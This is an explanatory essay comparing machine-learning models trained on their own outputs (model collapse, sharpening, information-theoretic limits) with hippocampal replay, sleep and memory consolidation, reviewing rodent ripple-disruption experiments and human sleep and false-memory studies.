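# Training on Self-Generated Data, Compared with Sleep Replay and Memory Consolidation

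## What self-generated training data is and how memory consolidation works

Self-generated training data is data that a learner produces and then trains on. For example, a language model may train on text it wrote, or a classifier may train on labels it gave to pictures. The closest counterpart in brains is replay, in which the brain reactivates patterns of nerve-cell activity that represent earlier experiences. Replay occurs during sleep and quiet rest, and neuroscientists link it to consolidation, the process that turns a new, fragile memory into a lasting one.

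A model's outputs come entirely from the model, so it is hard to see what it could learn from them. Li, Sun and Deng (2026) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* that the results of training on them are mixed. Systems that trained on their own machine-checked proofs reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. But models that train round after round on their raw outputs lose variety and get worse, an effect called model collapse that Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) described in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Animals appear to benefit from their own replay every night.

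### What training does

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training. One of the smallest models describes a bent coin and has a single parameter, p, the probability of heads. Suppose the data are ten flips, seven of them heads. Values of p are compared using a loss, a score of how badly the model's predictions fit the data. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each observed outcome, averaged over the examples. For these ten flips, the loss is lowest at p = 0.7. Training therefore sets p to 0.7, which gives a learned distribution of 0.7 for heads and 0.3 for tails. Sampling from the model means drawing new flips with those odds.

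A language model works the same way with billions of parameters. Its distribution covers the next word or word fragment, given the text so far. It writes by drawing from this distribution, adding the result to the text, and repeating. No formula gives the best parameters directly, so training uses gradient descent. The training program works out which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, moves every parameter a small step in that direction, and repeats with the next examples. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

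Overfitting is when a model fits chance patterns in a sample so closely that it does worse on new cases. If a coin lands heads three times in three flips, the best-fitting probability of heads is p = 1, which makes tails impossible. Regularization is any change to training that limits how closely the model fits the sample so that it does better on new cases. For example, adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the data gives p = 4/5. This fits the three flips less well but, for nearly any real coin, predicts the next hundred better.

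KL divergence measures how far one distribution Q lies from another, P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero only when they are identical. For a fair coin P and the model with p = 0.7, it is about 0.087 in natural logarithms. For the overfitted model with p = 1, it is infinite because that model assigns zero probability to an outcome that happens half the time.

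Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material alone. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, describe the standard demonstration, in which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen (1989) taught a network a list of word pairs such as locomotive–dishtowel, then a second list with the same cues and new partners, such as locomotive–banana. People who learn two such lists still recall more than half of the first after mastering the second, but the network lost practically all of the first list before it got anything on the second right. The same connections held both lists, and nothing in the second round of training penalized forgetting the first.

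### Why unselected samples change nothing

If the coin model with p = 0.7 is trained on an unlimited number of its own flips, seventy per cent of them are heads, so the best-fitting value is still 0.7. More generally, when the data come from a distribution P, the expected loss of a candidate Q equals the entropy of P (its built-in unpredictability, which Q cannot affect) plus D(P‖Q), which reaches its minimum of zero when Q = P. If P is the model's own present distribution, the loss is already as low as it can be, and the expected gradient is zero. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this for models that retrain on a mixture of real and generated data. With unlimited samples, retraining leaves the best model the formula allows unchanged.

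Any gain or loss must therefore come from something else, such as the finite number of samples. Ten flips from the 0.7 model contain exactly seven heads only about 27 per cent of the time, and in every other round the parameter changes by chance alone. These changes don't reliably average out, because a round of ten heads sets p = 1, after which the model never produces a tail again. Bertrand and colleagues analysed the same process for a bell curve refitted repeatedly to its own samples. They found that the expected spread after t rounds is at most αᵗ times the original, where α is below 1 but approaches 1 as the number of samples grows, so more samples slow the collapse but don't prevent it.

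Imperfect fitting also changes the model. Training may stop early, or regularization may pull the model in a fixed direction. For example, the imaginary head and tail are harmless if added once, but adding them in every round pulls p towards one half.

Selecting which samples to train on can improve a model. Suppose the coin model flips twice and keeps only the outcome it rates as likelier. It keeps tails only when both flips are tails, which happens 9 per cent of the time, so training moves p, the probability of heads, from 0.7 to 0.91 without any outside information. The model has improved if heads was the right answer to some question, but has become more confidently wrong if tails was right.

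*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) studies this effect under the name "sharpening". It starts from the observation that language models often judge answers better than they produce them. One reason to expect this is that finding the most probable answer is intractable in the worst case, while computing the probability of a given answer is easy. In experiments on seven models and six tasks, drawing 50 answers and keeping the most probable one often beat the ordinary method of picking the most likely word at each step. Training some of the models on answers selected this way also improved their performance. The method depends on a correlation between an answer's probability and its correctness, which was visible in one small model's answers to a set of mathematics problems.

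What remains is added information, and here Li and colleagues give a precise account. Let X stand for the facts of the task and Zₜ for the model after t rounds, and let I(X; Zₜ) be their mutual information, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If each new model depends only on the previous model's outputs and on chance, the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, gives

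I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ)

so the best a closed loop can do is stand still. An outside signal S, such as a proof checker's verdicts, raises the ceiling to I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ). The extra term is what the signal reveals about the task beyond what the model already holds. Random sampling adds nothing to it; sampling only supplies a variety of candidates for the signal to choose among.

Li and colleagues conclude that synthetic data improves a model only when such an outside signal is present. That seems too strong if "improves" means "gives better answers", since the sharpened models gave better answers without one. The inequality limits what an observer with unlimited computing power could extract from the model. Real learners have limited computing power, so they can have plenty of room to improve within that limit. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*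 with AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman play by training on games against itself. By classical measures, its large trained network holds hardly more information than the short rules of its games, but for a learner with limited computing power, most of the work is figuring out the consequences of those rules.

### Four procedures under one name

Researchers speak of learning from oneself in at least four senses, and the differences matter for what can go wrong.

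A learner can reuse stored records. A game-playing program, for instance, keeps a buffer of past situations and outcomes and trains on them repeatedly. The records come from actual play, and on each pass the program can learn something it missed before.

A learner can instead train on samples from a learned generator, which is called generative replay when the samples stand in for past experience. This saves storage, but the generator's errors and omissions carry over into the training data.

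A model can also be trained to match its own predictions, as in self-distillation. The inputs may be real data, with only the targets coming from the model. These targets are often probability distributions ("80 per cent cat, 15 per cent fox") rather than single labels.

Finally, a language model can rewrite a text memory, notes that it will read later, without changing its parameters. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, "sleep-time compute", which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2025. The model summarizes past context for the user's next session. A poor summary can lose facts, but catastrophic forgetting in the strict sense cannot happen, because no training takes place.

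### The hippocampus, the neocortex and sleep

The neocortex is the outer sheet of the mammalian brain and holds most general knowledge and skill in perception and language. The hippocampus is a much smaller structure deep in each temporal lobe that quickly stores memories of single events. Much of the evidence for this division comes from brain damage. After surgeons removed large parts of the hippocampal system from both sides of his brain, a patient known as HM could barely form new memories of events. He also lost his memories of the weeks and months before the operation, but kept older memories and a normal intellect.

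Animal experiments show the same gradient. In two rat studies that McClelland and colleagues review, damage within a day of an experience reduced memory of it to chance level, while later damage did much less harm. Either the form or the location of the memory had changed in the meantime. This change takes days or weeks in rats, while the gradient extends over 15 years or more in some human patients.

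Researchers distinguish the two main kinds of sleep, non-REM (NREM) and REM, by brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone. *A dream EEG and mentation database* (Wong, Herzog and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard criteria. NREM sleep deepens through three stages. N1 is drowsiness, N2 has brief bursts of 12 to 16 cycles per second called spindles, and N3, or slow-wave sleep, has large waves of 0.5 to 4 cycles per second. REM sleep combines small, fast brain waves with rapid eye movements and slack muscles. A full sleep cycle takes 90 to 120 minutes, with slow-wave sleep dominating the early night and REM the late night, according to *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

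During slow-wave sleep and quiet waking, the hippocampus produces sharp-wave ripples, bursts of fast, nearly synchronous firing that last about a tenth of a second. Researchers see most replay during these ripples. Place cells are neurons that each fire when a rat is at a particular spot. In replay, they fire again in the same order as on a recent run, but the sequence is about 20 times faster.

Replay and ripples are separate, and replay can occur without a ripple. Widloski and Foster (2025) recorded such replays in rats in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*. Some replay also doesn't need the hippocampus. In *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus*, Thompson, Rollik and colleagues (2026) found replay of a learned skill in the mouse striatum, a region below the cortex. Human replay may follow the original order of events less strictly than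 rat replay. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026) reports that neurons that respond to particular concepts became active again in a way that reflected an episode's content but not the order in which it happened.

### Complementary learning systems

McClelland and colleagues proposed the theory of complementary learning systems to explain why the brain has a hippocampus when memories end up in the neocortex anyway, and why the transfer takes so long. They drew the theory largely from the behaviour of artificial networks.

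Their main example is a network, first built by David Rumelhart, that learns facts about living things, such as that a robin can fly. After 500 passes through the facts, its internal patterns had separated into plants and animals, and then into trees, flowers, birds and fish, though nobody had supplied those groupings. McClelland and colleagues then taught it about penguins, which are birds but swim and do not fly. The network learned the penguin facts quickly when trained on them alone, but it began to treat all animals, and to some extent even plants, as swimmers that cannot fly. Mixing the penguin facts with the old ones made learning much slower, but the network learned where penguins belonged with almost no interference with its earlier knowledge.

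This happens because each step of gradient descent adjusts the shared connections to fit the current example. If the network trains only on penguins, no other examples counteract those adjustments. With robins in the mix, any step that makes the network treat robins as flightless raises the loss on the next robin, and training on that robin reverses the change. The changes that last are those compatible with the whole mixture, such as a separate internal pattern for penguins.

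*What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) updated complementary learning systems theory and gave two reasons why the neocortex has to learn slowly. Each experience is a single sample, so small steps average over many of them and give a more accurate picture of the world. The right value for each connection also depends on all the others, so early corrections are noisy and weak. But slow learning alone isn't enough, because an animal that meets a lion at a watering hole needs to avoid the place after that one encounter.

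The hippocampus can store that encounter at once because it gives each experience its own sparse pattern of active cells, with little overlap even between similar events. But the hippocampus is not enough on its own either, because its capacity is limited and keeping the patterns separate hides what the events have in common. The neocortex therefore has to learn through replay. The hippocampus, which McClelland and colleagues call the teacher of the neocortex, reinstates the new episode there many times, mixed with other material, and each time the cortical connections shift a little.

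This account largely resolves the biological half of the puzzle. A sleeping animal takes in almost nothing from the world, but its neocortex still receives records of the day that its connections have not yet absorbed. These records come from the hippocampus and are the outside signal, in Li and colleagues' terms.

It is less clear where the old memories for the mixture come from. Kumaran and colleagues leave several possibilities open. The hippocampus might replay other episodes that it still stores, which would be like rereading records. Or the neocortex might produce patterns from its own general knowledge. This would be generative replay, and the cortex would risk rehearsing its own mistakes.

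Later findings have complicated the theory. Replay favours rewarded places and can construct routes that the animal never took. The neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits what it already knows. The idea that memories simply move from the hippocampus to the cortex also now has less support. Chen and colleagues review evidence that the hippocampus can stay involved in old memories, perhaps keeping the detail of episodes while the cortex holds the gist. The case for interleaving still holds, because it depends on how networks with shared connections learn, not on where an old memory is finally stored.

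### Replay and dreaming

The evidence on replay and the evidence on dreams come from different sources, so we can't assume that replay is the physiology of dreams. Researchers detect replay by recording from neurons, mostly in rodents, but learn about dreams from what people report when woken. They find replay mainly in NREM sleep and quiet rest. In the human recordings from concept neurons, ripples were rarer in REM sleep than in slow-wave sleep or waking.

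In an early laboratory study, people reported dreams after 80 per cent of awakenings from REM sleep and only 7 per cent from NREM, according to the review *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!* (2025), and the habit of equating REM sleep with dreaming persisted. Wong and colleagues put the present figures at about 85 per cent for REM and 40 to 60 per cent for NREM, with NREM dreams usually less vivid. Dreams and replay therefore overlap in time, at least in NREM sleep. But an experiment showing that replay strengthens a rat's memory of a maze is not evidence that dreaming does the same for a person, and the theory that dreams protect against overfitting needs separate evidence.

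### Four questions about any learning loop

The effect of training on self-generated material depends on four things. The first is what produces the material, because a store of records and a learned generator make different errors. The second is what outside information enters, which limits what the learner could come to know. The third is what, if anything, selects the material, because selection can move a model towards better answers or towards its existing biases. The fourth is the number of rounds, because a distortion too small to notice in one round can compound over twenty.

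In the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus produces the patterns replayed during sleep. The outside information is its record of recent episodes, and a bias towards reward partly determines which patterns are replayed. There are many rounds of replay, because compression lets one event recur repeatedly within a single sleep period.

Li and colleagues trained a model to judge whether replies met certain standards. The model had to infer the standards itself, with no outside standard to correct it, and its past judgements were the training signal for each new round. It grew steadily harsher until it was rejecting nearly everything, even though the replies stayed the same throughout and each round's criticisms looked reasonable when read alone.

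## Hippocampal replay in rodents when it is blocked, prolonged or lost

Complementary learning systems theory proposes that replay carries records of the day to the cortex. If so, blocking replay after learning should weaken a memory, and adding replay should strengthen it. Researchers can test both predictions in rats and mice because electrodes in the hippocampus detect a ripple early enough for a computer to cut it short or extend it. Most of these experiments support the theory. They also show that ripples during waking and sleep have different effects, and that the hippocampus replays routes the animal never took.

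### How researchers detect replay

Pavlides and Winson made the first such observation in 1989, according to the review *Reactivation, Replay, and Preplay*. They either let a rat run through the spot where a place cell fired or kept the rat away from it. The cell's activity in later sleep reflected how active it had been while the rat explored. According to *Sleep smart*, a review of sleep and learning, Wilson and McNaughton (1994) then found that place cells that had fired together during learning tended to fire together again in the sleep that followed. Later recordings from larger groups of cells showed that the order of firing during this reactivation also matched the order on the track, which is replay in the strict sense.

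To find replay, researchers now usually work backwards from the firing of many cells to a position. They first measure fᵢ(x), the average firing rate of each cell i at each position x while the animal runs. Then they divide a ripple into short windows of length τ, count the spikes nᵢ from each cell in each window, and apply Bayes' rule:

P(x | n) ∝ P(x) · Π fᵢ(x)^nᵢ · exp(−τ Σ fᵢ(x))

Suppose cell A fires 20 times a second at the left end of a track and once a second at the right end, and cell B does the reverse. If A fires once in a time window and B stays silent, the left end is 20 times as likely as the right, assuming both were equally likely beforehand. If B fires alone in a later window, the decoded position has moved to the right end. A series of windows whose decoded positions trace a path along the track counts as a replay.

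Random firing can also decode to an orderly path, especially when few cells are active. Researchers therefore scramble the data, for example by swapping the cells' labels, and check whether the real sequences are more orderly than the scrambled ones. *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay* (2026) compared ripples with scrambled controls and found substantial sequential structure in only about 45 per cent of waking ripples and 15 per cent of ripples in sleep after a task. Most ripples in sleep may therefore contain no clear replay, or none that current methods can detect.

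### Blocking ripples during sleep

In 2009 Girardeau and colleagues trained rats to find food on an eight-armed maze and disrupted their ripples during sleep afterwards. A computer detected each ripple and triggered an electrical pulse that interrupted it. Control rats received pulses outside ripples. This control is essential because an electrical pulse to the hippocampus might do harm whenever it arrives. The rats with disrupted ripples learned more slowly than the controls and consistently performed worse, according to the 2018 review *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*.

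In *Disruption of ripple-associated hippocampal activity during rest impairs spatial learning*, Ego-Stengel and Wilson (2010) trained each rat daily on two identical navigation tasks, each followed by an hour in which the rat could rest or sleep. They disrupted ripples after only one of the tasks, and the rats learned the other task faster.

Neither experiment isolates replay, because stopping a ripple stops everything that happens in it. The 2018 review points out that the harm could instead come from disturbing the ripple state or from damaging traces already stored. Gridchyn and colleagues (2020) used a more selective method. They taught rats food locations in two environments and then, while the rats rested, disrupted hippocampal firing only when it matched one of the two. The rats' memory suffered only for that environment, which is hard to explain by general damage.

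*Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema* (Bhattarai and Dragoi, 2026) used a harder task. The researchers trained rats for six to eight weeks on six pairs of flavours and places. A flavour at the start of the maze indicated which of six arms held food of that flavour. Once the rats had mastered these pairs, the researchers replaced three or all six of the flavours with new ones. The rats learned the new pairs in about one session, with three trials for each pair, followed by sleep or rest. The original set had taken them about 16 sessions.

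Bhattarai and Dragoi then trained four more rats and used pulses to disrupt their ripples during the sleep and rest after the first two sessions with new pairs. The rats failed to learn the new pairs that day, though they still remembered the old ones. They made moderate progress within the second session but lost it over the next disrupted rest. When the pulses came 200 milliseconds after each ripple was detected, which spared the ripples, the rats learned the new pairs after a single session. The sample was small, but because the pulses impaired learning only when they coincided with ripples, the experiment is good evidence that ripples matter.

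The rats still did well on the new pairs the next day, after an undisturbed night, so the disruption had not erased the memory. Ripples in the first hours after training therefore sped up learning, but the rats could still learn later, through ripples or some other process.

Ripples also seem to support memory through their effects outside the hippocampus. *Emerging many-to-one weighted mapping in hippocampus-amygdala network underlies memory formation* (2024) reports that silencing the amygdala, a region involved in fear, during sleep ripples impaired memory in mice that had just had fear training. This supports the idea that the hippocampus passes information to other regions during ripples, although the study silenced the amygdala, not the neocortex.

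Other findings weaken the link between ripples and memory. *Deficit in hippocampal ripples does not preclude spatial memory formation* describes mice with an Alzheimer's-like condition that could learn which arms of a maze held food despite severely impaired ripples. These mice had lived with the impairment for a long time and had more ripples in the cortex than healthy mice, so their brains may have compensated in a way that a rat's can't within an hour. In a different Alzheimer's strain, Shipley, Abrate and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted hippocampal replay is associated with reduced offline map stabilisation*, found that less stable place-cell maps and poor memory accompanied disrupted replay. But the disease changes much else in the brain, so results from these strains can't settle what replay does.

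Blocking ripples also leaves some reactivation intact. Widloski and Foster recorded replay without ripples in waking rats, and reactivation also occurs during dentate spikes, which are brief bursts of activity in a neighbouring part of the hippocampus. McHugh, Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues (2024) found in *Offline hippocampal reactivation during dentate spikes supports flexible memory* that this reactivation supports memory too. The ripple experiments may therefore underestimate how much memory depends on reactivation as a whole.

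### Blocking and lengthening ripples in waking animals

Animals also have ripples when they pause during a task, and blocking these has had mixed results. Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues (2012), in *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory*, interrupted waking ripples in six rats and gave control pulses to four others. The rats had to alternate between the two outer arms of a W-shaped track, returning to the centre each time, so they had to remember which outer arm they had visited last. Interrupting the ripples impaired learning and performance throughout training, but place cells still fired in the right spots and reactivation after the task was normal.

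By contrast, Deceuninck and Kloosterman (2024), in *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, found that disrupting these ripples had no effect on rats' memory for new places. One of their tasks used only five rats, and they had no positive control, a task on which their disruption was known to cause a deficit. The null result could therefore reflect a weakness in the method, or waking ripples may matter more for choosing the next move than for storing a place.

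Researchers reported in 2019 that lengthening waking ripples improves rats' performance on the alternation task. They gave hippocampal cells a light-sensitive protein that made them fire when lit. Whenever a computer detected a ripple, it switched on the light for 100 milliseconds, which roughly doubled the ripple's length. In comparisons across 20 rats, longer ripples led to more correct choices of outer arm than either no light or light delivered 400 to 1,000 milliseconds after a ripple. The rats with longer ripples also reached 80 per cent correct in fewer sessions. The return to the centre arm, which doesn't depend on remembering the last choice, did not improve. In five rats, cutting ripples short made the choice of outer arm worse.

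The light contained no information about the maze, so the improvement must have come from information already in the rats' brains. The cells that joined during the added time were mostly slow-firing and had been silent at the start of the ripple. They tended to represent the outer arms, where the rat would go next. Light at random moments mostly activated the same cells as ordinary short ripples, and their firing contained little spatial information. It seems that a ripple already under way determined which cells the light could recruit, and that the extra time let the hippocampus cover more of a planned route.

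This result concerns planning at least as much as consolidation, because the rats were awake and about to choose. *Large sharp-wave ripples promote hippocampo-cortical memory reactivation and consolidation* (2025) describes a more direct test of consolidation, in sleeping mice. A subset of large ripples accompanied reactivation in both the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, and became more frequent in sleep after new learning. Boosting ripples with light during sleep strengthened reactivation in both regions and, according to Neuroscience News, improved the mice's memory retention. Together with the blocking experiments, this provides evidence from both suppressing and boosting ripples during sleep.

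### What happens when an animal loses sleep

Rats kept awake after learning still have plenty of ripples, but less replay occurs during them. In *Sleep loss diminishes hippocampal reactivation and replay*, Giri, Kaya and colleagues (2023) recorded seven rats over 16 sessions. In each session, a rat spent about an hour on an unfamiliar track. In some sessions it then slept and rested for about nine hours. In the others, the researchers first kept it awake for five hours by tapping the cage or stroking the rat with a soft brush, then let it sleep.

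In the second half of the sleepless period, the rats had more ripples than in undisturbed sessions (0.57 a second, compared with 0.46), but a smaller share of them decoded to a continuous path through the track (19 per cent, compared with 27). Giri and colleagues counted a path as continuous if the decoded position moved less than 40 centimetres between neighbouring time windows, at least three times in a row. Some paths will meet that standard by chance, but this should affect both conditions about equally, because the cells fired at similar rates during ripples whether or not the rats had slept.

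Reactivation also faded sooner, lasting about 1.5 hours in sleepless rats and 2.6 hours in undisturbed ones. Giri and colleagues measured reactivation by checking whether pairs of cells that fired together on the track did so again afterward, allowing for pairs that already fired together before the rat saw the track. Four of the seven sleepless sessions showed virtually no reactivation.

Recovery sleep did not restore replay to its normal level. Replay occurred in 17 per cent of ripples, compared with 26 per cent in undisturbed sessions at the same hour. Reactivation rose when the rats slept, but to less than a fifth of its level in early natural sleep. Part of the shortfall in reactivation may be due to the time that had passed, since reactivation fades over hours even in rats that sleep normally.

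Giri and colleagues suggest that a rat kept awake may keep learning new patterns that interfere with those from the track. They recorded brain activity but did not test the rats' memory, so the link to forgetting depends on other studies showing that sleep loss harms memory. The forgotten memory may also survive in some form. In *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation* (2026), sleep-deprived mice failed to recognize a mouse they had met before. After researchers used light to reactivate the memory, the mice stopped treating that mouse as a stranger, even in a test two days later, so the sleep loss had blocked access to the memory without destroying it.

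The recordings can also be used to estimate how often replay occurs in normal sleep. In early natural sleep, rats had about 0.57 ripples a second, and 27 per cent of the ripples with enough active cells to decode contained a path. That is as many as 550 replays an hour.

### Replay of paths the animal never took

Hippocampal replay can include sequences that the animal never experienced. Gupta and colleagues (2010) had rats run laps around a maze in one direction and kept them from turning back. The rats' place cells sometimes fired in the order of a shortcut that the rats had been prevented from taking. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* shows how this could happen without any planning. In the model, stored experiences are replayed partly at random, with stronger ones more likely to be chosen, and a replay can move from part of one lap to a nearby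 part of another. When a simulated animal ran fixed laps, much as the rats did, its replays included shortcuts.

Stella and colleagues (2019) found that replay resembled a recording even less in rats that slept after foraging in an open arena. The replayed paths looked like Brownian motion, the jitter of a dust grain in water, in which each step goes in a random direction. The test is how far a path gets from its start over time. In four times the time, an animal moving steadily in one direction gets four times as far, while a random walk gets only twice as far on average because many of its steps cancel out.

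Later work suggests that this pattern is not universal. *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay* found that in animals on narrow tracks, a considerable share of ripples contained steady movement in one direction. *Dynamical modulation of hippocampal replay through firing rate adaptation* (2026) found that after a memory task, waking replay spread out faster than sleeping replay in the same animals. The shape of the path therefore depends on the animal's state as well as on the task it has just done.

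The evidence fits the view that the hippocampus is a generator that works from stored pieces of experience. Each piece of Gupta's shortcuts came from a place the rat knew, but the order was new. Bhattarai and Dragoi found that during rest, cells for a new flavour and cells for its place began to fire together in combinations that matched the rats' later correct choices. They regard this as separate from replay because it anticipates what the animal will do rather than repeating what it did. However, the rats had already found each new flavour at its place three times, so the combinations drew on past experience. The review *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* goes further and argues that the hippocampus regularly represents alternatives to past, present and expected experience.

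Recombining stored pieces adds no new facts about the maze, but it can reveal what the known facts imply. A rat that has only run laps could learn from such a replay that two corridors connect, and a replay that follows a random walk could rehearse parts of an arena the rat rarely visits. But a sleeping rat can't check whether a wall blocks a replayed shortcut. If its cortex learns from an impossible route, the mistake will last at least until the rat next tries that route.

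### How the brain selects and mixes memories

Replay can also preserve details of a particular run through a maze. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Selection of experience for memory by hippocampal sharp wave ripples*, used the fact that the cells active on a maze change gradually from one trial to the next, so the pattern of firing identifies the trial as well as the place. On some trials, ripples occurred while the animals paused to eat their reward, and the firing in these ripples usually matched the trial that had just ended. During later sleep, ripples kept replaying the trials that waking ripples had reactivated most often.

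Yang and colleagues propose that waking ripples tag experiences for consolidation. The waking brain would then select what is consolidated, and food would influence that selection by prompting the pause in which ripples occur. But the evidence is correlational. A trial that left a strong trace for some other reason might be replayed during both waking and sleep without the first replay causing the second. To test for causation, researchers would have to suppress ripples after chosen trials and see whether those trials are then missing from sleep replay.

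Selecting among recent experiences does not solve the problem of protecting older memories. In *Sleep microstructure organizes memory replay*, Chang and colleagues (2025) found that sleeping mice replay older and recent memories largely at different times, rather than mixing them at random as one proposal suggests (the penguin example). They tracked the mice's pupils while recording from the hippocampus. During NREM sleep the pupils repeatedly shrank and widened. Replay of recent experiences dominated when the pupils were small, and replay of older memories occurred mainly when they were wide.

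Disrupting ripples while the mice's pupils were small impaired their recall of recent memories, but the same disruption while the pupils were wide had no effect on behaviour. This again shows that the timing of the pulse matters, even within a single stage of sleep. It does not show that replaying recent and older memories at separate times protects the older ones, because recall of older memories did not measurably worsen when the researchers disrupted ripples while the pupils were wide.

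Lefèvre, Trouche and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampal Ripple Diversity organises Neuronal Reactivation Dynamics in the Offline Brain*, found a similar division between two types of ripple. In their account, one type incorporates recent experience, while the other repeats older patterns of activity and gradually updates them. Both findings indicate that at least some of the old memories in the mixture come from the hippocampus itself, though "older" in such experiments need not mean the months or years over which human memories consolidate.

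During sleep, mice seem to replay mainly new and mainly old material in short alternating blocks rather than in a random mixture. This could still prevent forgetting if each block is short enough that the cortex changes only slightly before the next one begins.

### From rodent mazes to people

Recordings from people show some of the same features. Schwimmbeck, Niediek and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,097 neurons in ten epilepsy patients over 21 nights, after the patients did a memory task. During ripples in NREM sleep, activity flowed from the hippocampus to the cortex, as the theory predicts. Dash, Claudino and colleagues (2026), in *Constricted pupil states index neural replay during wakeful rest in humans*, studied 25 people who practised a sequence of movements with short breaks. Replay during the breaks tended to occur when people's pupils were small, and people with more replay improved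 more between bouts of practice.

These studies measured replay without blocking or lengthening it, so they can't show that it caused the improvement. The tasks also differ from much of human learning. A rat in a maze has to learn which arm holds food, which is easy to score, while much of what people know consists of facts and concepts that they use in many settings. Bhattarai and Dragoi's flavour task comes somewhat closer, because the rats learned a general rule and applied it to new cases. But the rats needed to see the landmarks around the room, and when the researchers hid these behind black curtains, performance on pairs the rats already knew fell to chance.

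## False memories and other failures of consolidation

People remember more after sleeping than after an equally long time awake, but the difference is moderate. *The sleep benefit in episodic memory* (Berres and Erdfelder, 2021) combined 823 effect sizes from 177 articles and found an average of g = 0.44. Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread (the standard deviation) of individual scores. At 0.44, the average person who slept remembers more than about 67 per cent of those who stayed awake.

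This average doesn't show whether sleep helps because replay strengthens the memory or merely because sleep keeps new experiences from interfering with it. To separate the two, researchers had people learn word pairs, sleep or stay awake, and then learn a second, overlapping list. If sleep had strengthened memory for the original pairs, the second list should have interfered with it less. An influential 2006 study found this effect, but Abel, Nickl and colleagues (2023) note in *The role of sleep for memory consolidation* that its sample was small. Bailes, Caldwell and colleagues (2020) repeated the protocol in *Does sleep protect memories against interference?* and could not reproduce the effect.

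Other claims about which memories sleep favours have also been challenged. Ashton and Cairney (2021), in *Future-relevant memories are not selectively strengthened during sleep*, found in two experiments that sleep helped people retain word pairs whether or not they knew a test was coming. This contradicts a well-known finding that sleep mainly strengthens memories that people expect to need. Cunningham, Stickgold and Kensinger (2022), in *Investigating the effects of sleep and sleep loss*, warn that publication bias may have exaggerated the importance of sleep for emotional memories.

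Studies of lost sleep suggest a smaller effect on retention. In *Sleep Deprivation and Memory*, Newbury, Crowley and colleagues (2021) found that a sleepless night after learning reduced memory by g = 0.28, while one before learning reduced it by 0.62. Tiredness during the test may explain part of the 0.28, because the deficit shrank when people had a chance to catch up on sleep first. The study also found signs of publication bias. In *A systematic and meta-analytic review of the impact of sleep restriction*, Crowley, Alderman and colleagues (2024) found an effect of 0.29 for shortened sleep and no signs of publication bias.

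Memory consolidation may not require sleep. *Resting States and Memory Consolidation* puts the benefit of a short waking rest for verbal memory at 0.38. A benefit would be expected if replay matters, since replay also occurs in rats during quiet rest. Sleep probably does help memory, but the benefit varies with the task. *A complementary learning systems model of how sleep moderates retrieval practice effects* cites a 2021 review by Cordi and Rasch that reached the same conclusion, and suggests that sleep reorganizes memories more than it stabilizes them. If so, the errors people make after sleep should be as informative as their correct answers.

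### Remembering words that were never on the list

Psychologists usually study false memories with the Deese-Roediger-McDermott task. People see or hear a list of related words, such as nurse, sick, hospital and dentist, that leaves out the word connecting them, doctor. When they later try to write down the list, many include "doctor", called the lure, and are often confident that it was on the list. One explanation is that people store the general meaning of the list (its gist) alongside the exact words and forget the gist more slowly. Another is that each word partly activates its associates, and people mistake the resulting activation of "doctor" for a memory of seeing or hearing it.

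Payne, Schacter and colleagues (2009), in *The role of sleep in false memory formation*, played eight lists of 12 words to 140 students. Some heard them at 9 p.m. and wrote down what they remembered at 9 the next morning, while the others heard them at 9 a.m. and did the same that evening. The students who had slept recalled more of the 96 list words (21.9, against 15.7) but also more of the eight lures (3.6, against 2.9). They wrote down slightly fewer other wrong words, so they weren't just guessing more freely.

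Payne and colleagues also tested some students only 20 minutes after the lists. Compared with this group, students recalled 43 per cent fewer list words after a day awake and 29 per cent fewer after a night's sleep. They recalled 22 per cent fewer lures after the day but practically the same number after the night. In another experiment with 30 students, those who napped for an average of 88 minutes recalled 4.3 lures, while those who watched a film recalled 2.9. Both groups recalled the same number of list words.

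The sleep recordings fit poorly with the standard theory. Most replay occurs in slow-wave sleep, yet students who had more slow-wave sleep recalled fewer list words, both overnight (r = −0.47) and after the nap (r = −0.54). Payne and colleagues suggest that recalling these lists depends more on meaning than on the detailed memories that slow-wave sleep is thought to help. With only 21 and 15 sleepers, neither correlation is precise, though both were negative and similar in size.

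Fenn and colleagues got the opposite result for lures in *Reduced false memory after sleep* (2009). They tested recognition instead of recall, showing people words and asking whether each had been on the lists. In all three experiments, people who had slept accepted fewer lures than people who had stayed awake. In the second, for example, the rates were 74 per cent and 86 per cent.

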